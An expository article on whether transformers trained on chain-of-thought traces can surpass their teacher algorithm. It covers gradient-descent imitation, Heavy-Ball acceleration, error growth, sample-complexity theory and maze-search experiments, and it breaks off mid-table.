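# Whether supervised chain-of-thought training can take a transformer beyond its teacher algorithm

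## The question and the terms it needs

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It can learn to carry out an algorithm. Researchers run the algorithm on many problems, record its intermediate steps, and train the network to write such steps itself. One would expect the network, at best, to copy the algorithm faithfully.

Suppose a model trains on thousands of recorded runs of one slow but reliable algorithm and, after some further training, writes the steps of a faster algorithm that never appeared in the training data. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, proved that this happens in one simple setting. Their transformer first copies gradient descent, then trains against the correct answer at every step, and arrives at the faster Heavy-Ball method. It is much less clear how far anything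 similar holds for other tasks and other kinds of training.

### Writing steps, and learning to write them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes generation as a loop. The network turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, passes these lists through its layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one token, usually a likely one, appends it to the input, and runs the network again on the longer input. The loop stops when the network produces a special end marker. The network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same throughout.

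A chain of thought (CoT) is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out, and reads back, before its final answer. A single pass through the model's layers allows only a limited amount of computation, but a model may be able to reach a result over many passes that it could not reach in one, if each pass leaves a partial result for the next to use. The term began as the name of a prompting technique, in which users put worked reasoning into the prompt and the model continued in the same way. Developers now train models to produce these chains by default. In the theoretical work, the steps need not be words. Each step in Cai and Cao's setting is a list of numbers, the current estimate of an answer, which the model appends to its input as a language model appends a token.

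The teacher algorithm is the procedure whose recorded steps serve as training targets. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from its target. Supervision is trajectory-level if the loss scores every intermediate step, not only the last. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) compared training on written steps with training on final answers alone. Written steps made models generalise sooner, but did not enable them to solve tasks of higher algorithmic complexity, such as finding the elements that two lists share.

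Another choice in training is which earlier steps the model sees when it predicts the next one. Under teacher forcing, a model predicting step five sees the teacher's steps one to four, regardless of what it would have written itself. Jurafsky and Martin use the same term for ordinary language-model training, where the model always predicts the next word from the correct preceding text. They liken this to Claude Shannon's game in which a player guesses the next word of a hidden passage, hears the correct word, writes it down even if the guess was wrong, and continues from there.

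Teacher forcing lets a computer process the steps in parallel, because all the inputs exist before training starts. *The Past Frames the Future* (2026), a paper on video generation, also credits it with stable training and with giving later training a good starting point. But a model in use has no teacher's record and must continue from its own steps, including the slightly wrong ones. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) points out that resetting the input to the correct history after every mistake gives the model no practice at continuing from a mistake.

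Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, showed how errors can build up across steps in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. In one failure, each step adds a small error that nothing corrects, and the mean squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. In another, each step multiplies the existing errors, and the error grows exponentially.

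Training without teacher forcing removes the mismatch. The model writes steps one to four itself, and the loss is computed on what it then writes for step five. An early step also affects the loss through the later steps built on it, so training can favour a first step because it improves the fourth. The mathematics is much harder, though, because each step depends on the parameters through all the steps before it.

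### Gradient descent on two numbers

The central results concern linear regression, the task of finding the hidden weights in a rule that multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the products. For example, if a rule has two features and hidden weights 3 and 2, the features (2, 0) give the output 6 and (0, 1) give 2. The task is to recover the weights from these two examples alone.

Gradient descent (GD) does this by repeated correction. It starts from a guess, measures how wrong the guess is on the examples, and moves the guess a little in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, which is against the gradient. With $n$ examples, features $x_i$, outputs $y_i$ and current estimate $w_t$, one update is

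$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\,(x_i^\top w_t - y_i).$$

The bracket holds the prediction error on example $i$, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move. Starting from (0, 0) with $\eta = 0.4$, the first weight moves by $0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 6 = 2.4$ and the second by $0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 2 = 0.4$. Three updates give:

| Step | First weight (true value 3) | Second weight (true value 2) | Squared distance from the truth |
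|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.92 |
| 2 | 2.88 | 0.72 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 2.976 | 0.976 | 1.05 |

After two updates, the first weight is nearly right but the second is still far off. Each update removes 80% of the remaining error in the first weight and only 20% in the second, because the examples carry a stronger signal about the first. Raising $\eta$ would speed up the second weight, but above $\eta = 1$ the first would overshoot by more with each update. A faster method has to account for this difference between the weights.

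In-context weight prediction turns the exercise into a task for a transformer. The input contains the examples and a starting estimate of zero, and the correct output is the list of hidden weights. (These regression weights are part of the problem and are different from the network's own parameters, which people also call weights.) "In-context" means that the parameters stay fixed and all information about the particular problem is in the input. Every training problem has freshly drawn hidden weights, so memorising answers is useless, and the parameters have to encode a procedure that works on whatever examples the input contains.

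Earlier work mostly trained transformers to predict the output for one new input. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, trained theirs to output the weights themselves. Each written step is therefore a complete estimate of the weights, which can be compared with the corresponding row of a table like the one above. They proved that their one-layer transformer can do no better than a single GD update if it has to answer at once, but can learn to perform many updates if it writes them out. Without the chain of thought, there would hardly be an algorithm to improve on.

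### Four training signals

The same transformer can learn from quite different kinds of feedback, and most of what follows depends on which kind it gets.

| Training signal | Steps in the model's input | What training scores |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's next step | The teacher's, under teacher forcing | Every step, against the teacher's next one |
| The true answer at every step | The model's own | Every step, against the correct final answer |
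| The model's own selected traces | Steps from a trace that the model wrote earlier | Every step of the traces that passed a filter |
| An outcome reward | The model's own | The final answer only |

The imitation stage of Cai and Cao's procedure trains the model on the teacher's next step. A perfect copy of the teacher has zero loss, and any departure counts as an error even if it is an improvement. If imitation alone ever produces a model that outperforms the teacher, the improvement must come from something other than the targets. Huang and colleagues used the true weight vector as the target for the last step, so their version is not quite pure imitation.

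In the truth-supervised stage, the loss no longer depends on the teacher. For the two-weight problem, the target would be (3, 2) at all three steps. A model that can make only a limited correction per step will miss at first, and the loss is the sum of its errors. GD's errors in the table add up to 2.92 + 1.65 + 1.05 = 5.62, and any procedure with a lower average total over many such problems scores better. The loss therefore gives no advantage to copying GD once the model can express a faster procedure. This stage requires the right answer to every training problem. Researchers have those answers in a regression experiment because they draw the hidden weights themselves, but elsewhere they are often hard to obtain.

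Cai and Cao compare their first stage to next-token pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and their second to reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on a score for its own behaviour. They offer the comparison only as motivation. The comparison is loose because the second stage still supplies the full correct answer at each step, which is far more information than a typical reward.

In filtered self-training, researchers sample many of the model's own attempts at each problem, keep the correct or short ones, and train the model on those. The filter determines what the model learns to imitate, as the teacher did before. Filtering can make a good behavior more common, but only if the model already produces it occasionally. The method suits tasks where the steps are text and a program can check the result, such as producing search traces, which are text records of the states a search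 algorithm visits, including dead ends.

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Jurafsky and Martin describe its main use in current language models, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes out its reasoning, a program checks the answer, and training makes responses that pass the check more probable. The model can reach the answer by any method, but a single right-or-wrong result after hundreds of steps gives little information about which steps helped. Developers typically apply such rewards to a model already trained on worked solutions, so it is hard to tell afterwards how much each kind of training contributed.

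### Three measures of "better"

"Better than the teacher" can mean at least three measurable things, and a model may be better in one sense but not in another.

Methods that approach an answer gradually are usually compared by their error after the same number of steps. Takanami and Pehlevan plot their model's mean squared error at each step against that of true GD at the same step; the two errors are equal when the model copies GD perfectly. In the example above, GD's third estimate had a squared distance of 1.05, so a model whose third estimate had a squared distance of 0.5 would have beaten it.

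Another comparison fixes the quality of the answer and counts the steps needed to reach it. In the example, GD needs nine updates to bring the squared distance under 0.1, so a procedure that needed five would be better. The two comparisons usually agree, but they can differ because a method can lead early and then stall. Counting steps to a correct answer makes more sense for search problems, where a half-finished solution has no obvious error to measure.

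The remaining measure is accuracy, the share of test problems solved, preferably problems that were not in the training data. Most language-model benchmarks report this figure. An exact search algorithm with enough time solves every solvable problem, so a student can at best match its accuracy and can outperform it only by taking fewer steps. If the teacher makes mistakes or runs out of time, the student can also exceed its accuracy. A gain in accuracy may also come simply from writing longer chains, in which case the student has not improved on the number of steps.

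### Two senses of "new"

Cai and Cao describe their result as "new", in quotation marks, and explain that they mean an algorithm unseen during training. Heavy-Ball is a decades-old textbook method, but it is new in this sense because none of the training targets came from a run of it.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden draws a similar distinction for people, between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had before. A woman who comes up with one of Shakespeare's images on her own is creative in the first sense. Boden adds that one might withhold the credit if somebody had been steering the conversation towards the image and had already mentioned some of its key ideas. A training procedure can steer in the same way, through the design of the network or the choice of loss, without showing the network the algorithm.

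AI systems have also found procedures that are new to science. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in about $n^{2.25}$ operations, down from the roughly $n^{2.37}$ that decades of human work had reached. Shpilka (2026) gives an explicit form of the algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that in November OpenAI released a 111-page preprint with a partly machine-checked proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

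Rediscovering Heavy-Ball is a much smaller achievement, but it allows a cleaner test. In a regression experiment, the researchers generate every training target themselves, so they can be certain that none came from the faster method. This is not possible with a model trained on a large part of the web, because its data probably includes descriptions of most known algorithms.

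## How a transformer learns to copy gradient descent

Researchers can now explain in detail how a transformer copies gradient descent for linear regression. Huang and colleagues wrote down parameters with which a small transformer performs gradient descent exactly, and proved that training finds them. Takanami and Pehlevan worked out how many recorded steps the training needs, and what goes wrong with fewer.

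### One pass as one update

Huang and colleagues give the network its problem as a matrix. Each of the $n$ examples fills one column, with its $d$ features on top, its output below them, and zeros underneath. One more column holds the current estimate of the weights and a 1 that marks it as an estimate:

$$Z_0=\begin{bmatrix} x_1&\cdots&x_n&0\\ y_1&\cdots&y_n&0\\ 0&\cdots&0&w_0\\ 0&\cdots&0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

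When the model writes a step, it appends another column like the last one, with the new estimate in it.

The network is a single attention layer. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, which are columns here. The layer computes a score for each pair of columns, and each column then receives a sum of what the others pass on, weighted by the scores. Standard transformers first put the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one. Linear self-attention leaves softmax out, and this makes an exact analysis of training possible. The layer computes

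$$f(Z)=Z+VZ\cdot\frac{Z^\top WZ}{n},$$

where the matrix $W$ determines the scores and $V$ determines what each column passes on. The new estimate appears in the last column of the output.

Gradient descent needs only three nonzero blocks in these two matrices. Two are in $W$, an identity matrix and a single entry of $-1$. Together they turn the last column, which holds the estimate $w$, into the scoring vector $(w,-1,0,0)$. Multiplying this vector with the column of example $i$ gives $x_i^\top w-y_i$, the prediction error on that example. The third block, in $V$, is $-\eta$ times the identity matrix, so each example contributes $-\eta x_i$. The layer multiplies each contribution by that example's prediction error, adds them up, divides by $n$ and adds the result to the old estimate, which is exactly the GD update.

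In the two-weight problem from the previous section, the estimate after one update is (2.4, 0.4). The two examples then have scores $2\times2.4-6=-1.2$ and $0.4-2=-1.6$. The layer adds (0.48, 0.32), so the new estimate is (2.88, 0.72), which matches the table in that section.

The earlier estimates stay in the input, but they get a score of zero because their columns are zero wherever the scoring vector is nonzero. Each new estimate therefore depends only on the examples and the latest estimate, which is all gradient descent requires. A method with momentum, such as Heavy-Ball, also requires the estimate before the latest, because it adds a multiple of the previous step to each new one.

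### One step against many

Without a chain of thought, the best the one-layer model can do is a single gradient descent step with learning rate $n/(n+d+1)$. To prove this, Huang and colleagues replaced the target (the true weights) with the result of this step and showed that doing so changes the loss only by a constant. Any parameters that reproduce the step are therefore optimal.

One step does not solve the problem. With $d$ weights and $n$ examples, their formula implies that a share $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ of the initial squared error remains on average. For 10 weights and 20 examples, this is 11/31, or about 35%. The initial error grows in proportion to $d$, so the remaining error is of order $d^2/n$. A one-step model would need far more than $d^2$ examples to make this error small, although $d$ noise-free examples normally determine $d$ weights exactly.

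The benefit of additional GD steps depends on the sample covariance $S=\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, the matrix of averaged products of the input features. $S$ multiplies each of its eigenvectors by a single number, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. Each GD update multiplies the remaining error in that eigenvector's direction by $1-\eta\lambda$. The two-weight problem has eigenvalues 2 and 0.5. With $\eta=0.4$, the factors are 0.2 and 0.8, which is why the second weight converged more slowly.

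If $n$ is much larger than $d$, all eigenvalues are close to 1, and the error shrinks by about the same factor in every direction. About $\log d$ written steps then bring the total squared error down to $1/\mathrm{poly}(d)$, which means it falls at least as fast as some power of $1/d$. For example, if $\eta=0.4$ and every eigenvalue is exactly 1, fourteen steps reduce a squared error of 1,000 to below one thousandth, and twenty-eight steps reduce a squared error of one million to below one millionth.

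### What training finds

The existence of good parameters does not guarantee that training reaches them. Huang and colleagues studied gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the parameters move continuously against the gradient of the loss. They proved that gradient flow brings the loss close to zero in a time that grows only with $\log d$. Training here uses a version of gradient descent to adjust the network's parameters, while the trained network itself performs gradient descent on an estimate of the regression weights.

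The proof tracks the two trainable blocks separately in each direction. When $S$ is close to the identity matrix, the directions hardly influence each other, and in each one the blocks approach the values that produce GD. A small error remains in each direction, and the errors could add up to a large one over $d$ directions. The proof then shows that these errors shrink exponentially once the blocks are close enough to those values.

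The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The number of examples is of order $d\log^5 d$. For 1,000 weights, the factor $\log^5 d$ is already about 16,000.
- The features are Gaussian and the outputs contain no noise.
- All blocks that GD does not use start at zero. The two trainable blocks start with the right signs and with the same eigenvectors.
- The entry $-1$ in $W$ stays fixed. Otherwise training could scale one block up and another down without changing the output, and there would be many equivalent solutions.

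The special starting point seems to matter mainly for the proof. In an experiment with 10 weights, 20 examples and $\eta=0.4$, Huang and colleagues trained from random parameters for 750 iterations. The entries that GD doesn't need shrank to nearly zero, and the rest matched the predicted pattern up to a common scaling. The error was close to zero with 10 written steps and fell further as the number of steps increased to 40.

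The large number of examples is a more serious restriction for testing whether a model can beat its teacher. Cai and Cao point out that Heavy-Ball and GD converge equally fast when $S$ is close to the identity matrix. A single learning rate then suits every direction, so momentum does not help. Even if the model could have departed from its teacher, doing so would not have sped up convergence here.

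Huang and colleagues also proved that the trained model works on inputs unlike those it trained on. The features may follow a different distribution, as long as each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of its covariance stays between 0 and $2/\eta$ (5 for $\eta=0.4$), with some margin at both ends. GD has the same limits, because its error shrinks only where $1-\eta\lambda$ lies between $-1$ and 1. The copy therefore works where the teacher would, which is good evidence that the model has learned the update rule and not just a shortcut for the training inputs. It can also write more steps than the training records contained. The proof has to account for the model working from its own slightly wrong estimates, and it shows that the resulting errors add up to a small total.

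### The true answer as the last target

Huang and colleagues' last target is the true weight vector instead of a GD estimate, so one might expect it to pull the model away from GD.

Training the last step on the true answer instead of the next step of gradient descent (GD) hardly changes what the transformer learns, because GD has almost reached the true answer by then. Huang and colleagues split the gradient of the loss into two parts. One is the gradient for imitating GD at every step, including the last. The other is proportional to the gap between GD's final estimate and the truth. After about $\log d$ steps with $S$ close to the identity, this gap is tiny, so its effect on the parameters is tiny too.

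With short records, GD's last estimate and the true answer would differ. In the two-weight problem, GD's third estimate is (2.976, 0.976), while the truth is (3, 2). Using the true answer as the third target would favour a larger correction of the second weight than GD makes. The model without a chain of thought is the extreme case, since the truth is its only target. Its best learning rate, $n/(n+d+1)$, depends on the size of the problem and not on the teacher's $\eta$. The difference between the targets has a much larger effect in Cai and Cao's truth-supervised stage, because the true answer is the target at every step, including the early ones where GD is still far from it.

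### How many recorded steps a copy needs

Huang and colleagues assumed an unlimited supply of training problems, whereas Takanami and Pehlevan asked what a model learns from a limited number. Each of their problems has $D$ hidden weights and $L$ examples, whose outputs may contain noise. The training data consist of $M$ problems, each with a record of $K$ GD steps. As the problems grow large, the results depend on the ratios $\alpha=L/D$, the number of examples per weight, and $\tau=M/D$, the number of training problems per weight.

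They simplified the attention layer until one trainable $D\times D$ matrix $A$ remained. If $X$ holds the features of the examples as columns and $y$ their outputs, the model's update is

$$\hat w_{t+1}=\hat w_t+\frac1L X\left(X^\top A\hat w_t+\eta y\right).$$

The term with $\eta y$ pushes the estimate in the same direction at every step. The term with $A$ depends on the current estimate and has to weaken that push as the estimate improves. With $A=-\eta I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, the two terms together give GD.

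A count of equations shows how much data is necessary. The matrix $A$ has $D^2$ unknown entries. The first step of each record starts from an estimate of zero, where $A$ has no effect, so a record of $K$ steps contains only $K-1$ useful ones. Each useful step supplies $D$ equations, provided that there are more examples than weights. The data therefore determine $A$ if $M(K-1)D$ exceeds $D^2$. Takanami and Pehlevan call the quantity

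$$\varphi=\tau(K-1)$$

the training CoT budget, and the condition becomes $\varphi>1$. With 100 weights, 101 records of two steps would just be enough, and so would 21 records of six steps.

Longer records can replace additional problems because each new GD step produces an estimate that is not a combination of the earlier ones. Takanami and Pehlevan suggest that for other teachers the variety of the recorded states may matter more than their number. If successive steps are nearly redundant, the transformer could learn more from short records of many different problems than from long records of a few.

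With fewer examples than weights, each step supplies only $L$ equations, because the examples show the update only in the directions their features cover. The budget must then exceed $1/\alpha$. Takanami and Pehlevan compare this to learning to sort from lists without duplicates. A learner who sees [2, 1, 3] become [1, 2, 3] cannot tell whether the rule is to sort, or to remove duplicates and then sort, because the two rules give different results only on lists with a repeated number.

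The full condition for exact recovery of GD is $\varphi>\max\{1,1/\alpha\}$. When the data meet it, training gives exactly $A=-\eta I$, and the model follows GD for any number of steps, even far beyond $K$. For example, a model trained on records of two steps can run GD correctly for fifty. The model also has GD's limitations. When there are fewer examples than weights, the examples do not determine the answer, and neither GD nor the model reaches it.

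Below the threshold, many different matrices reproduce every recorded step perfectly. Takanami and Pehlevan include a very weak penalty on large entries, so training selects the smallest of these matrices, which is generally not the one for GD. The training loss is practically zero in either case and gives no warning. The difference shows when the model writes many steps on a new problem. For a small enough learning rate, they found four kinds of long-run behaviour:

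| Examples per weight ($\alpha$) | Training budget ($\varphi$) | Error after many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | Above both 1 and $1/\alpha$ | The same as GD's |
| Fewer than 1 | Between $\varphi_+$ and $1/\alpha$ | Stays bounded |
| Fewer than 1 | Between $\varphi_-$ and $\varphi_+$ | Grows exponentially |
| Fewer than 1 | Below $\varphi_-$ | Grows with the square of the number of steps |
| More than 1 | Below 1 | Grows with the square of the number of steps |

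The critical values $\varphi_-$ and $\varphi_+$ depend on $\alpha$.

### Why long reasoning fails

Researchers call it overthinking when a model's results get worse as it reasons for longer. In Takanami and Pehlevan's model, the two kinds of error growth described earlier, additive and multiplicative, come from different faults in the learned update.

In error accumulation, the term with $A$ is missing in some direction, so the update in that direction doesn't shrink as the estimate approaches the true value. For example, the second weight in the two-weight problem has a true value of 2. If the term is missing for that weight, the faulty model adds 0.4 at every step and writes 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, while GD writes 0.4, 0.72, 0.976 and so on. The faulty model reaches the true value after five steps but keeps adding 0.4, so it is at 8 after twenty steps.

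For the first six steps, this broken rule is at least as accurate on the second weight as the GD it was supposed to copy. Beating the teacher in a short test is therefore weak evidence that a model has found a better algorithm, because the model may instead have lost the part of the update that slows it down.

In error amplification, the update includes the term with $A$ but gets it wrong, and each step enlarges the current estimate. If the faulty model added 10% of its current estimate at each step, on top of the constant 0.4, its estimate of the second weight would be about 23 after twenty steps and about 466 after fifty. With accumulation alone, it would be 20 after fifty steps.

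These faults explain why, in the table, more training data can make long runs worse. With fewer examples than weights, a larger budget can change the error's growth from quadratic to exponential. With very few recorded steps, the model has learned almost nothing about how to use its current estimate, and the constant push accumulates. With somewhat more, it uses the current estimate, but it has not learned from the examples how to do so correctly in every direction, and in some directions it amplifies errors. At larger budgets the growth stops. Some directions may still be unstable, but the examples no longer push the estimate along them. At budgets above $1/\alpha$, the model recovers GD.

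To test whether these results depend on the simplified layer, Takanami and Pehlevan also trained complete attention layers, one linear and one with softmax. They used 32 weights, 24 examples and records of two steps. In both layers, the error over long runs was fairly low at small budgets, grew rapidly at intermediate ones, and then dropped abruptly as the behaviour became stable. The softmax layer did not show a clear division between accumulation and amplification, probably because its response to an error changes from step to step. They also cite a report of a similar dip and recovery in the performance of language models during fine-tuning on long chains of thought. Their theory might explain this pattern, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

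A transformer can also learn an update without recorded steps. In *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026), Takanami and Pehlevan had earlier trained a similar model without any teacher steps. It learned to move from an estimate of zero towards the true weights in a single pass, which they then applied repeatedly. Depending on the data, repetition made the error fall, level off or grow. For noise-free problems with two examples per weight, their formula implies that repetition helps only with more than 3.5 training problems per weight. Training on two-step GD records requires just over 1. The first threshold marks a falling error and the second an exact copy, so they are not quite equivalent, but the comparison suggests that recorded steps can considerably reduce the data needed.

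The model trained on the ground truth did not discover momentum either. Its update is gradient descent with a learned matrix in place of the learning rate. Training covered only one pass, so it could not favour an update for its effect on later updates, and the fixed parameters restricted the model to using only the latest estimate.

The model trained on GD records has an even stricter limit, because its input contains the examples and the current estimate but no earlier estimates. Without the previous estimate, the model cannot calculate its previous move, so it cannot represent momentum, whatever its training targets are. Takanami and Pehlevan chose this format partly because hiding earlier steps can help a model continue beyond the length of its training records. Their results describe copying precisely, but they cannot show whether a less restricted model would go further.

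### What the statistical theory counts as an error

The equation count above applies to one kind of model. In *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) developed a more general theory of how much recorded steps help a learner. They start from a set $\mathcal H$ of candidate procedures, each of which produces a trace (its intermediate steps) and an answer for every input. One of the candidates, $h_\star$, generated the training data. The learner may choose any candidate that matches all the traces and answers it has seen, and the test checks only that candidate's answers.

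Traces help because a wrong procedure usually gives itself away in its steps before it does so in its answers. Suppose a candidate gives a wrong answer on 1% of inputs. A random example without a trace exposes it only one time in a hundred. If its trace differs from the teacher's on half of all inputs, an example with a trace exposes it at least half the time. Altabaa and colleagues define the CoT information at error level $\varepsilon$ as

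$$\mathcal I(\varepsilon)=\inf_{h}\,-\log \Pr\left[h\text{ and }h_\star\text{ agree on both trace and answer}\right],$$

where $h$ ranges over all candidates whose answers are wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. It thus measures how easy it is to expose the bad candidate that is hardest to catch. For a finite set of candidates, the number of examples that suffices to get the error down to $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ is

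$$m=\frac{\log|\mathcal H|+\log(1/\delta)}{\mathcal I(\varepsilon)}.$$

Without traces, $\varepsilon$ replaces $\mathcal I(\varepsilon)$. In the example, if this candidate is the hardest to expose, $\mathcal I(\varepsilon)$ is about 0.69 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, so one example with a trace is worth about seventy without one.

Altabaa and colleagues tested the theory on finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a few states. The trace was the list of states visited. For ten-symbol strings, the theory predicted that traces would reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 600, and in simulations the factor was between 100 and 1,000. Most of the benefit came from the early part of the trace. In another task, where each new symbol depended on a weighted sum of the previous eight, the predicted factor was 6 and the observed factor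 was about 5.

Traces never hurt in this theory if one of the candidates generated the data, but they can hurt without that assumption. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which some candidate gets every answer right but no candidate can reproduce any of the traces. A learner that tries to match both traces and answers then has no basis for choosing among the candidates, while one that ignores the traces can still learn. In this version of the theory, a learner's success is measured against the candidate that best predicts the recorded answers.

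In the main version, Altabaa and colleagues define an error as any disagreement with the teacher $h_\star$, whether or not $h_\star$ is right, so the best possible result is to match the teacher's answers on every input. If the teacher's answer is GD's tenth estimate, a student that outputs a more accurate estimate has made an error. The theory can give the number of examples a student needs to match its teacher, but it doesn't cover a student that does better.

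## Whether models trained on written steps learn the procedure

Takanami and Pehlevan could tell from a single matrix whether their model had learned gradient descent. Larger networks rarely allow such a direct check, so researchers have to judge them by their behaviour. A network that has learned a procedure should follow it even on problems unlike those in training. One that has only learned what the written steps look like can still do well on familiar problems, but it has no procedure for later training to improve.

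### Right answers after wrong steps

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The teacher was A\*, a search algorithm that at each step examines the candidate cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled from the start and the estimated distance left to the goal. Each trace lists the cells that A\* adds to its candidates and the cells it has finished with, along with both distances for each cell. The network had about 380 million parameters and was trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its trace and a correct path. A program then replayed every trace the trained model wrote and rejected it at the first illegal operation, such as finishing with a cell that had never been a candidate.

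A model trained on mazes without loops found a valid path in 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid trace. For a second model, trained on grids with randomly placed walls, the figures were 56.2% and 81.1%, so almost a fifth of its valid paths followed a trace that broke the rules of A\*.

This check is strict, because a trace contains hundreds of operations and one error makes it invalid. If a model got 99.9% of operations right, only about 74% of its 300-operation traces would be valid, yet it would be fair to say that it had learned A\*.

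Occasional slips explain the results on harder mazes less well. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. Within that range, 87.9% of its correct paths had valid traces. On mazes that need 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the share was 51.8%, whereas a constant rate of slips per token would give roughly 78%. The share of mazes solved fell from 67.8% to 16.2%. They also tested a model trained on loop-free mazes on 100 grids with no maze, which are about the easiest problems for A\*, and it solved five.

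Whether a model's answers follow from its written steps also depends on how long it is trained. Pengmei and colleagues followed a 12-layer transformer as it learned to answer questions about a synthetic database, such as which of three people is tallest. The model had to write out the three heights before answering. At first it got both the steps and the answers wrong. Then it went through a phase in which it often gave the right answer after wrong steps. The answers and steps agreed only after more training. The model had apparently found a shortcut to the answer before it learned to follow the steps. On harder tasks this phase was more pronounced and ended later.

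Training of the maze models may have ended in a similar phase. It covered about 2 million examples, or four passes through the data, while Pengmei and colleagues' models were trained on up to 51 million much shorter examples.

### Traces from the wrong maze

If models benefit from traces because the content teaches them the procedure, irrelevant content should remove the benefit. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by shuffling the traces, so that each maze came with a different maze's trace, followed by the correct path for the original maze. They compared this with training on correct traces and with training on paths alone. They then repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model with 8 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on 50,000 mazes with traces in plain English. All models in this table were trained on loop-free mazes, and the figures are percentages of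 test mazes solved.

| Model | Test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, from scratch | Same kind as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Small, from scratch | Loop-free, long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Small, from scratch | Open caves with loops | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same kind as in training | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Loop-free, long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
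| Qwen3-8B | Open caves with loops | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

Training on swapped traces helped the small model about as much as training on correct ones, although none of the traces it then wrote was valid for the maze it was given. Small models trained and tested on grids with randomly placed walls did much better with swapped traces than with correct ones (89.1% against 56.2%). A second pair of runs from different starting parameters gave 86.8% and 64.9%.

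The models trained on swapped traces cannot have improved by learning A\*. Their written tokens have nothing to do with the maze, so those tokens cannot hold partial results. These models must work out the path in their internal activations, perhaps using the many extra forward passes that a long trace provides.

Correct traces may do worse because they teach a model to rely on its trace when it writes the path, so a faulty trace leads to a faulty path. A model trained on swapped traces learns to ignore them. Two other results fit this explanation. About 36% of the responses from the model trained on correct loop-free traces contained a malformed trace, compared with about 10% for the model trained on swapped loop-free traces. Training on a mixture of correct and swapped traces also gave lower accuracy than training on either kind alone, as one would expect if a mixture makes it unclear whether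 to rely on the trace.

For Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the content of the traces clearly mattered. Training on swapped traces gave no improvement over training on paths alone. Correct traces raised its success on mazes with long corridors from 78.2% to 99.3%, and on all loop-free mazes every correct path came with a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with those for the small models, and note that swapped training still beat the model without fine-tuning, which solved about 1% of the loop-free mazes. But the comparison with paths alone is fairer because it isolates the effect of the traces. They also point out that Qwen's earlier training may have included maze problems, in which case it may only have needed to learn the answer format. In open caves, however, training on correct traces produced worse results than training on paths alone, and only a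 third of the correct paths had valid traces.

Content should matter most when each step stores a result that the network cannot easily recompute. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tested this on tasks such as multiplication and found that removing every token except numbers and symbols from the written steps made little difference to accuracy. Replacing each written number with a single special token improved results on five-digit multiplication but hurt them on problems with larger stored numbers. Models could thus do without the wording as long as they kept the intermediate results. *State over Tokens* (2025) also argues that researchers should treat reasoning tokens as the stored state of a computation, regardless of their meaning in English.

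Huang and colleagues' one-layer network, which copies gradient descent, is an extreme case of dependence on the content of the written steps. It needs its own latest estimate for every update, so estimates from a different regression problem would be useless to it. A deep network with thousands of extra passes has other ways to reach an answer, so its success with swapped traces does not mean that content is irrelevant for all models.

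### New combinations, lengths and formats

Another test of whether a model has learned the procedure leaves the training steps intact and changes the problem. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using short strings of letters and two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Asked to apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, the model should write the intermediate result NCCY and then the answer CCYN.

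The models had 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and were trained from scratch. On the pairs of operations seen in training, accuracy was 100%. When the training data contained every pair except F2 followed by F2, accuracy on this missing pair was 0.01%. The model wrote the first intermediate string correctly every time and then applied the wrong operation to it. Another model, which had only seen F1 followed by F2, had to apply them in the opposite order. It used the familiar order, so its steps were all wrong, but its answers were all correct because the order of these two operations does not affect the result. With a third operation, which reverses the string, the order does matter, and both steps and answers were wrong every time.

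Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models on strings with two operations. The table gives the percentage of responses in which all steps and the answer were correct.

| Change from training | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
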